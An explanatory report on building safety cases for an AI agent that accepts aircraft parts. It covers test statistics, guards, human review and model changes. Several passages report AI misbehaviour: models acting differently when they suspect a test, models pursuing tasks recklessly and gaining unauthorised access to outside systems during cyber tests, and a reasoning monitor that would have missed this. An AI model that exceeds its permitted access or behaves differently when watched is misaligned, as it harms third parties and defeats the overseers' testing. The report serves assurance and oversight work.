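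The parts agent faces the same kind of decision when it finds a discrepancy in a certificate and has to reject the part. If one certificate in 1,000 is invalid, an agent that accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time. The company should therefore report accuracy separately for valid and invalid certificates.

### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones. A certificate archive contains the layouts that suppliers used in the past, and a new supplier may use a different one. Testing 10,000 certificates from ten suppliers is also weaker evidence than testing 10,000 independent cases, because many of the certificates are nearly identical. The company should choose cases from every supplier.

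Conditions can also change during or after the test. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems. It classified 105 as mainly about how agents behave, but only 14 as mainly about whether results stay valid over time. If the supplier updates the model halfway through a six-year test, the company may have to start the test again.

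Forgers are a bigger problem because they can keep trying. If the agent accepts 1% of a certain kind of forgery, a forger who sends 300 different ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The company can hire people to attack the agent, but if the agent rejects all 300 of their forgeries, the 1% bound applies only to forgeries like theirs. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their reliability measures, so a good score on those measures is no evidence that the agent can resist a forger.

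Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records that resembled real use. It also describes how an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. A model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may also behave worse, because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

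A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while in another, similar changes had little effect on models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. None of this research concerns aircraft parts, so it is unknown how suspecting a test would affect a purchasing agent.

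A model is probably much more likely to detect a test when it is given a folder of invented suppliers in which every third document is a forgery than when it is given a routine certificate. The company could plant altered certificates among a day's real deliveries and block the matching stock entries so that no mechanic could use that stock. If the agent rejected a smaller share of these certificates than it did in the laboratory, the laboratory result would be too optimistic.

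### Evidence from whole trajectories

A test that checks only the result can miss a dangerous action along the way. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a way to combine several checks on an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its inputs, tool calls and outputs on one task. Huang tried it on 456 recorded runs from a simulated telephone company, with four attempts at each of 114 customer service tasks. Each added check found problems in runs that the earlier ones had passed.

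| Check added | Question it answers | Runs with a problem found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Did the agent reach the required result? | 231 |
| Rule checker | Did it break any of 19 company rules? | 391 |
| Support checker | Did the agent's own information support certain actions? | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Does the run resemble ones that failed? | 407 |

One rule forbade the agent from restoring a phone line once it had read that the line's contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs and the agent broke it in 30, yet the outcome check passed 22 of those 30 runs. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold them more. It broke none of the rules, but the support checker found that the sale contradicted what the agent had just read.

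Huang then records each requirement in a ledger, along with the exact system it applies to, the standard of evidence it needs, and one of three statuses: established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The rule about ended contracts is not established for the original agent, because the agent broke it. The rule is established for every run of the same agent with a guard that blocks these actions, as long as all such actions go through the guard and the guard has the right records.

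The ledger would suit the parts agent. A guard could establish that the agent never accepts a part before the damage check. If the agent rejected 298 of 300 certificates with altered part numbers, the requirement to reject such certificates would be addressed but not established. Whether a certificate is genuine would be unaddressed until someone asked the manufacturer, because the trajectory records the certificate's contents but not whether they are true.

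Huang also shows how an assessor can overstate the result of a test with no failures. In 456 runs, the agent never broke a rule against making two tool calls in one message. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.66%. Because they come from only 114 tasks, Huang prefers a bound of 2.6%. Even that bound applies only to tasks like those in the test.

Better outcome tests would not solve the problem either, because an agent can break a rule and still get the right result. Huang divides the risk accordingly:

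P(rule broken) ≤ P(wrong result) + P(rule broken but right result)

An outcome test measures only the first term on the right. If the company shows that the parts agent gets the wrong result at most once in 1,000 lines, it still needs separate evidence about the lines where the agent skipped a check and the part happened to be good.

None of the proposed methods puts an upper limit on how often the agent would break the rules in real use, and deliberate attacks would need separate tests. Huang does not treat the 49 runs with no detected problem as safe, because the checks cover only the requirements someone wrote down. The recordings come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and Huang used simplified versions of several of the checks. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing the checks but do not show how well current agents perform.

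None of the checks can detect when someone has misled the agent with true facts. A seller could send a pump's genuine certificate and the record of its last overhaul, but leave out a report that the pump was later dropped. The agent could follow every rule and have support for every action, and still accept a damaged pump. The company could require sellers to declare any later damage, but only once someone had thought of this gap, and a dishonest seller could still lie.

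## Can limited authority and human review make up for missing evidence?

Limited authority can make up for much of the missing evidence, because it is easier to show that a simple program blocks an action than to show that a language model will never attempt it. Human review makes up for less, since people who check an AI's work can miss more than half of its hidden errors and still feel confident.

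### Simple parts around an untrusted one

When engineers cannot fully trust a component, they usually add a second one to compensate for it, and put most of their assurance effort into the second. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this where a result is hard to produce but easy to check. For example, choosing a supplier for a fuel pump means weighing prices, delivery dates and reputations, but checking that the supplier is on the approved list takes a single lookup.

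The second component only has to keep the system inside a "viability domain", a safe region of operation, and it can do this without a model of how the first component works. Nuclear reactor operators, for instance, can rely on a few measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow without monitoring every detail of the core. The parts agent's viability domain might require every accepted part to have a certificate from a listed issuer and a recorded damage check. The agent could then reach its decisions in any way, as long as the stock records met those conditions.

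Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for dealing with risk mostly by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. A maintenance company would make the same mistake if its only safeguard against uncertified parts were the line "never accept a part without a certificate" in the agent's instructions.

Permissions are the simplest limit. The parts agent needs to read the stock list and write to suppliers, but not to edit the approved list, change its own limits or delete records. If its login does not allow the last three actions, the company does not need evidence that the agent would avoid them.

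Spending and quantity limits reduce the size of a mistake but don't prevent it. For safety, a quantity limit is more useful than a spending limit. The company could cap acceptances at 300 a day, which would rarely delay the usual 200 lines but would stop a malfunctioning agent from accepting thousands of parts overnight. It could also limit a new supplier to 20 parts until a manufacturer has confirmed some of the certificates.

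The company can make some actions easier to reverse. For example, it could keep newly accepted parts in a locked cage for two days, so that the manufacturer has time to reply and a clerk has time to undo a wrong acceptance before a mechanic fits the part. A person should approve irreversible actions, such as sending a drawing, before the agent takes them.

Staged authority, which starts the agent on cabin fittings and adds engine parts later, limits the harm the agent can do while the company collects evidence. If the agent accepts 3,000 cabin fittings and none is unsafe, the rule of three puts its error rate for these parts below about one in 1,000. This result is weak evidence about engine parts, which have different paperwork and give forgers more to gain, so each stage needs its own evidence.

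Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. The Military Aviation Authority mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches as possible safeguards for drones whose AI adapts in flight. For the parts agent, the switch should disable its login, because a message asking it to stop works only if the model complies. The company has to decide what happens to unfinished work. If the agent has accepted three of five batches when a clerk stops it, the whole delivery should go back into quarantine. Clerks must also be able to do the work by hand for a few days, or they will hesitate to use the switch.

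Using several of these limits together is called defence in depth. Each limit can also introduce hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which can itself fail. A guard that often blocks good parts delays repairs and gives staff a reason to want it switched off.

### What a guard can block

A guard can enforce any rule that a programmer can state exactly and check against reliable data. The table applies this to the parts agent.

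| Problem | Can a guard block it? | What the guard or the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| An order goes to an unlisted supplier | Yes | An approved list that the agent cannot edit |
| The certificate number is missing | Yes | The number format that each issuer uses |
| One batch is about to go into both engines | Yes | Correct batch numbers and job records |
| The part is under a safety warning | Yes, once the warning is in the system | A current list of warnings |
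| The agent proposes an alternative part number | Partly | A list of alternatives that engineers have approved; an engineer must judge any others |
| The record overstates how many flights a part has left | Partly | The original figures; the guard can do the subtraction but cannot tell whether the figures are true |
| The certificate is a skilled forgery | No | The manufacturer's confirmation |
| Someone dropped the part after its last inspection | No | A physical inspection, and an honest seller |
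| The agent never orders a part that a job needs | No, because there is no action to block | A separate alarm for overdue jobs |

The guard must get its data independently of the agent. Otherwise, if the agent misreads a number on a certificate, the guard checks the wrong number. The guard should read the scanned certificate through separate software, or use a barcode that the stores worker scans from the part.

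Even if a forgery is skilled, the guard can hold the part until the manufacturer has confirmed the certificate. The company then relies on the manufacturer's records and on getting an answer, rather than on anyone's judgement of the document.

### What a proof of the guard would establish

AI has made computer-checked proofs far cheaper, so even a maintenance company could now ask for one. An engineer would first write a rule in a formal language, for example, that no part can become "accepted" without a damage check and a certificate number, whatever requests the agent sends. An AI would then write the proof, and a conventional program called a proof checker would verify every step. The company doesn't have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof.

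The proof covers every possible request, including any that a hidden instruction in a quote might cause, and not just the cases someone tested. For this one rule, the company would no longer need hundreds of thousands of failure-free lines.

The proof would not show that the rule was the right one. Suppose the company wants every part to have a valid certificate, and the engineer writes this as "the certificate number is not blank". If a certificate has no number and "not stated" is entered in the record, the guard lets the part through, which is consistent with the proof. The proof also assumes that every acceptance goes through the guard and that someone actually did the damage check.

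Experience with aircraft suggests that choosing the wrong rule is a bigger risk than software failing to follow it. Developers of aircraft software use very little formal proof, yet the accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe came from requirements that missed a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor, so proving that the software met them would not have exposed the problem.

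A proof is probably more useful to a maintenance company than to an aircraft manufacturer, because the maintenance company has less practice in writing dependable software. But the company should use some of the testing time it saves to have clerks and mechanics read the rule in plain words and look for cases like "not stated".

### The arithmetic of review

Companies mostly rely on people to catch the mistakes that no guard can block. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the MAP survey, in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

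The rate of unsafe lines after review is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. If the parts agent makes an unsafe error once in 1,000 lines, it makes 50 a year.

| Share of errors that review misses | Unsafe lines per 100,000 | Unsafe lines a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 every two years |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | 30 | 15 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 |

A reviewer who misses 30% of the errors therefore lets through thirty times as many unsafe lines as one who misses 1%.

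Review is attractive partly because it could greatly reduce testing. By the rule of three, directly showing an error rate of at most one in 100,000 requires 300,000 lines without a failure. But the company could instead test the agent on 3,000 lines to show that it errs at most once in 1,000, and test the clerk on 300 planted errors to show that the clerk misses at most 1%, provided that neither test produces a failure. Each result has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. This shortcut works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's real ones and the clerk checks them no more carefully than usual.

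### How well people check AI output

The available experiments do not support a figure near 1%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In some tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 such tasks and missed it in the other 43 (61%).

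The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the defects (57%) than beginners did (17%).

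A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects when the previous task had openly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a clerk who sees about one error a week among 1,000 correct lines would probably be less careful again by the time the next error arrives.

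Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to judge answers from an agent that searches the web. In an early trial, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed it. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met and linked each to the evidence. Twelve people tried both displays and judged 77% of answers correctly with the new one and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a study. With the new display they found errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so some showed a requirement as met when it was not.

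Experts also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers of a scientific paper found about a third of its ten major errors. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training helped only modestly.

How many defects a reviewer finds depends heavily on how much of the source they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that could check an AI-written financial brief against the original company statements one line at a time. The reviewer caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A human clerk also can't find a misread digit without opening the certificate, though the study isn't direct evidence about people.

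The maintenance company may not have time for careful checking. If each line took 10.8 minutes, as the successful checks of programs did, checking 200 lines a day would take 36 hours of work, which is more than four full-time clerks could do. Checking a certificate should be quicker than checking a program, but one clerk working an eight-hour day would have only 2.4 minutes per line.

The company could have the clerk review only the doubtful lines, if the agent can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For the parts agent, the clerk would have to review 78 or 59 lines a day at those rates, and aircraft parts would need a target far higher than 76%. A company should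 therefore compare agents on how well they flag their own mistakes as well as on how many they make.

These results may not carry over well to a stores department. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that researchers have only begun to study real workplaces. A clerk who compares part numbers all day might do much better than a student looking for a subtle fault in a program. But at least half of the outputs in the two experiments on agents were wrong, so participants had more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one error in 1,000 lines.

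The company can measure how often its own clerks catch errors by planting altered certificates, with a block to keep the parts off the shelf. Two a day would give it 300 results in about seven months. Clerks would also see about 11 errors a week instead of one, which might keep them alert. The company should probably tell them about the programme, though this might make the results slightly better than their usual performance.

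It can also change what it asks clerks to do. Dissanayake and colleagues mention earlier work on making people think about a problem before they see the AI's answer. A clerk could type the part number from the label on the pump without seeing the agent's version, and a conventional program could compare the two. The clerk would then have to look at the part before approving a line.

### When two checks fail together

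Multiplying the agent's error rate by the reviewer's average miss rate assumes that the agent's errors are no harder to spot than other errors. They are often harder to spot, because a blurred digit or a good forgery can mislead both the agent and the reviewer. Adding a guard makes this difference more noticeable.

Suppose the agent makes 40 clerical errors and ten errors of judgement a year, and the clerk who reviews its work misses 10% of the clerical errors and 60% of the errors of judgement. The clerk misses ten of the 50 errors, or 20%. The company then adds a guard that blocks all the clerical errors, leaving 20% of the total. Multiplying 20% by 20% gives 4%, or two errors a year, but six would get through because the clerk now sees only errors of judgement and misses 60% of them.

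Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on the same million random cases.

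Every program gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same geometry mistake. They checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

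Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had already acknowledged that the result came from one small problem. It concluded that extra versions may help less than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding tools and models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, across tools and languages.

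Voting still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. When two programs in a group shared a mistake, the vote did not correct it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting among five AI-written programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When a single model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30%.

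Language models also share errors when they judge documents or answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers, so a company that buys the two best models may not get two independent checks.

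Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of the questions are ambiguous even to people, so a panel might do better on less ambiguous ones, such as questions about part numbers.

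A panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, which suggests that the maintenance company could do better than voting by sending a certificate to the clerk whenever any one model objects. This would catch more errors than a majority vote but raise more false alarms.

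Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a second, different component probably makes a system considerably safer but adds much less to the confidence an assessor can claim, because nobody knows how independent the two components are. The company should use a second model if it can afford one, but the safety case should credit that model only for errors that tests show it can catch. The company could collect certificates that the first model misread and count how many the second model, or a clerk, reads correctly.

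### Evidence for containment

Limits on an agent work only if they are actually in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Anthropic had already disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

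Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. It also faulted the models for tending to discount evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. The models had been asked to carry out attacks and lacked the safeguards that released versions normally have, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about how a purchasing agent would behave, but they are strong evidence that a containment assumption can be false for months without anyone noticing.

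A safety case should therefore give evidence that the agent cannot reach the live ordering system during tests. Before each test, a conventional program could log in as the agent and use harmless dummy data to try every action the company believes it has blocked, such as sending an order or accepting an engine part. Someone other than the person who set up the system would confirm that every attempt failed, and repeat the check whenever the network or the permissions changed.

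The company also needs a way to detect containment failures. When Anthropic tested its monitoring tools on the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because it relied on the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor for the parts agent should therefore check the outgoing mail and stock records directly, whatever the agent has written about them.

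## How does a safety case stay valid when the model changes?

A safety case is valid only for the configuration that produced its evidence, so the maintenance company has to repeat much of its testing whenever the parts agent gets a new model. With a hosted model, this will happen every year or two, even if the company doesn't want to change models.

### Decades and months

An airliner typically flies for 20 to 30 years, and the US Air Force plans to keep B-52 bombers from the early 1960s flying into the 2050s. Language models last a year or two, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud.

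| Supplier | How long a model stays available | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 to 14 months for the last four models it retired | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI | 16 months for GPT-5 | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, and as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | 18 months, or 12 for some developers' models | Retirement date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before |
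| Google Cloud | About 12 months | Retirement date usually set at release |

These retirement dates can change. Google Cloud postponed Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement by four months. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months after giving notice, although it promises six months for general models. OpenAI and Microsoft can also retire a model early for safety or security reasons.

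If each model lasts 18 months, an airliner that flies for 25 years would outlast about 17 of them. The parts agent handles 75,000 lines in 18 months. If it accepted none of them unsafely, the rule of three would put its rate of unsafe acceptances below about one in 25,000. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 from use alone would take six years, and no hosted model is likely to last that long.

Retiring a model also limits what investigators can do after an accident. If an engine part fails three years after the agent accepted it, investigators can read the records but can't rerun the retired model. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and hopes to make old models available again, but has set no date.

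### What can change

The model is only one of the things that can change. The table lists the main ones for the parts agent.

| What changes | Who knows about it | Evidence it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The supplier, and the company if it asked for a fixed version | All tests of how the agent reads and judges certificates |
| The supplier's settings and servers | The supplier, or nobody until customers notice a fault | The same tests |
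| The agent's instructions | The company | Tests of anything the instructions affect |
| Connected tools, such as scanning software | Whoever maintains the tool, often another department | Tests of reading, and evidence that the agent cannot bypass the guard |
| Company data, such as the approved supplier list | The department that edits the data | Evidence that the guard blocks the right orders |
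| Parts suppliers' behaviour | The suppliers; the company may find out when a new layout or forgery arrives | The claim that test certificates resemble real ones |
| The agent's saved notes | Possibly nobody, unless someone reads them | Any test that the agent took before it wrote the note |

Changes on the supplier's side are the hardest to notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults in Anthropic's service in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4 while customers' software stayed the same. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into answers. A stray character in a serial number could break the link between a part and its records.

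In a small test by Chishti and colleagues, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but a model's answers vary between runs, so a single failure may be chance.

Even an announced change can remove something the safety case relies on. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting from the latest version of its programming interface. Customers had used this setting to make a model's answers less variable. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for two services, one that stores customers' instructions and one that runs their tests. The company deploying the agent should keep its own copies of its instructions and tests.

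Some services replace the model automatically. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off these upgrades, but then the agent stops working on the retirement date. Turning them off is the better choice for the parts agent, because a stopped agent mostly causes delay, while one running on an untested model could accept unfit parts. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, which the company should avoid because they could also switch the agent to an untested model.

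### What a new model can break

New models are usually better on average, but they can still fail on cases that the old model handled correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found such failures in updates within the same model family. It also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, that would show which cases had become worse. No single sign worked for every task, so the company can't safely retest only the certificates that look risky.

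Suppose the old model misreads 100 of 10,000 archived certificates and the new one misreads 50. If the old model read 40 of those 50 correctly, the new model makes 40 mistakes that the company's clerks have not learned to look for and its safeguards may not cover.

Detailed instructions may make this worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six model families on judging search results. In nearly all of them, new versions lost more of the old version's correct answers with prompts that required several steps of reasoning than with simpler prompts. The paper suggests this is because a small change in one step can change the whole result. A long checklist in the parts agent's instructions might be fragile in the same way, which is another reason to move its steps into guards.

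A new model may also follow the same rules less strictly. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three openly available models the same instructions and the same memory of having resisted pressure to cut corners. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a workplace decision and challenged its answer. All three models answered that they would comply, but under pressure the instructions and memory made one model much more compliant and had almost no effect on the other two.

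Some swaps between these models changed behaviour significantly and others did not. The models came from different developers, so an update within one family might have a smaller effect. Still, the company has to test the agent on urgent orders to find out whether a new model will skip a check on them, because it can't find out by asking the model.

### How engineers control a change

Safety engineers normally start from a frozen baseline, a record of the exact configuration they tested. When someone proposes a change, they work out which claims it could affect (impact analysis), rerun the relevant tests (regression testing) and ask the responsible person to approve the result. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a third party's model undermines this method because the system's owner can't freeze the model.

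If the parts agent got a new model, an impact analysis would show that some evidence still holds. The guard still blocks a part with no damage check, and the agent's login still can't edit the approved list. But the company has to repeat its tests of how the agent reads certificates. It also has to measure again how many of the agent's errors the clerks catch, because the new model's errors may be harder to spot. The company has less to redo when its safety case relies more on guards.

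Lee and colleagues suggest adding, for each update, a claim that the system remains acceptably safe. Part of their evidence is a comparison that finds no statistically significant decline from the previous version. That comparison is too weak for the parts agent. If the old model accepted three of 300 altered certificates and the new one accepted six, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though the errors had doubled. The new model should also have to meet the original limit.

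*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of tests for the regression stage. The company would run them whenever the model, the instructions or the main documents change, and would check the agent's answers for broken rules rather than differences in wording. The parts agent's tests could include altered part numbers, blurred scans, hidden instructions and cases based on every serious mistake the agent has made. The company should keep some cases secret from the staff who write the instructions, who might otherwise adjust the wording until the agent passes these tests without improving on others.

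Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each kind of risk instead of one overall score. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests of complex code, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations. The parts agent could have a stricter limit for engine parts than for cabin fittings.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and would suspend an agent when the supplier releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. It allows no exceptions for the two highest-risk groups. Suspension makes sense if the supplier has already changed the model the agent uses. If the old version is still available, the company can keep using it while the new one processes the same deliveries without permission to act. In a 60-day notice period, the new version would process about 8,000 delivery lines. Microsoft's government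 clouds, which a defence contractor may need for controlled data, usually allow only a 30-day overlap, enough for about 4,000 lines.

A regulator could approve a company's procedure for changing models once, instead of approving every new model. EU maintenance rules require prior approval for some changes, such as an extension of the work a company may do, and let the company manage others under a procedure the regulator has already approved. The company could add its tests, limits and approvals for new models to that procedure, and the regulator would check during audits that the company follows it.

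### Measuring safety in service

Tests run before a change can't show what happens months later. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safeguards to get work done and nothing bad happens at first. In the stores department, clerks might stop waiting for a manufacturer's confirmation when a repair is urgent, and later do the same when a repair is only running late.

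A dynamic assurance case connects claims to measurements from the working system. Denney and Pai, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, illustrate this with an aircraft that taxis by itself. One safeguard, which switches off the camera-based steering when the steering becomes unreliable, worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). In their invented example, the operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, and the safeguard fails to meet its original requirement in four of ten uses.

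Combining the two sets of results lowers the safeguard's estimated reliability to 71%. With other updated figures, this raises the estimated chance of an aircraft running off the side of the runway by 49%. Relaxing a second safeguard raises that chance to about 15 times the original figure, which exceeds the safety target. No aircraft has run off the side, so waiting for an accident would not have revealed either increase.

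UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count past harm or incidents, and leading indicators warn before harm occurs. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

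For the parts agent, a leading indicator could use the blind check in which a clerk types the part number from the label without seeing the agent's entry:

- Claim: the agent enters a wrong part number on at most one line in 1,000.
- Measurement: the number of lines each week on which the two entries differ and the agent was wrong.
- Exposure: one working week, or about 1,000 lines.
- Threshold: five wrong entries.
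- Action: a conventional program withdraws the agent's permission to accept engine parts. Clerks take over that work and recheck the engine parts on the shelf that the agent accepted since the last normal week. The agent gets its permission back when someone has found the cause and the agent has passed the frozen tests.

If the claim is true, the company should see at most about one wrong entry a week on average. It would see five or more by chance in about 0.4% of weeks, so an alarm set at five would go off falsely about once every five years. If a new model raised the error rate to one in 100, the alarm would go off in 97% of weeks. But if the rate rose only to three in 1,000, the alarm would take about five weeks on average to go off.

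The company would need another indicator for forgeries, such as the share of planted ones that the agent accepts. Ratiu and colleagues warn that a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal. They recommend checking for harm that occurred without earlier warning. Such harm would show that the company is measuring the wrong things.

UL 4600 also requires companies to link each measurement to the configuration that produced it. Otherwise, a year of good results from an old model could hide a bad first week from its replacement. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time between a change that makes an assumption false and the response to it. If the supplier changes its servers on Monday morning and the company restricts the agent on Friday morning, the latency is four days, or about 800 lines.

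Aviation offers little guidance on such thresholds. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review from the University of the Witwatersrand, finds that guidance on AI in service is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. The company would have to choose its own thresholds and defend them in the safety case.

### What suppliers publish and what a company needs

Other industries already use components whose makers don't know exactly what they will be used for. A chip maker may not know whether a chip will control a car's brakes or its wipers. Under ISO 26262, the chip maker can develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker assumes a use, develops the chip to the matching safety requirements and lists the conditions the buyer must meet, such as adding a separate circuit that restarts the chip if it freezes. The brake maker then checks that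 these assumptions hold for its design.

Under DO-178C, past use can count as evidence for bought-in aircraft software, but only if the user has reliable fault records and can show that the software and its setting have stayed similar enough. A hosted model may have millions of users, but their experience is poor evidence because most of them do unrelated work and the supplier can change its servers.

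Developers of leading models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. They typically cover general benchmarks, honesty and dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. The cards help a company choose a model, but they do not normally include how often the model misreads a serial number on a blurred scan, or what checks an aircraft parts buyer must add. Chishti and colleagues also note that suppliers rarely disclose which tasks a new version does worse than the previous one.

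A manufacturer or maintenance company could ask for the following in its contract, in addition to long-lasting logs and reports of other customers' faults:

- a fixed model version, with notice of any change to settings or servers that could affect its answers
- at least six months in which the old and new versions are both available
- early access to the new version, so that the company can run its own tests
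- a list of the tasks on which the new version did worse in the supplier's tests
- access to the retired version for accident investigators.

A large manufacturer is more likely to get these terms than a maintenance company. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's normal shutdown, but Microsoft does not extend retirement dates. Smaller companies could get better terms by negotiating together, perhaps through a trade association that keeps a shared set of test certificates.

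### Running an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights. If the company runs such a model on its own computers, no supplier can retire or change it, and controlled drawings can stay inside the company. Investigators can rerun the same model years later if the company has also kept the server software and suitable hardware.

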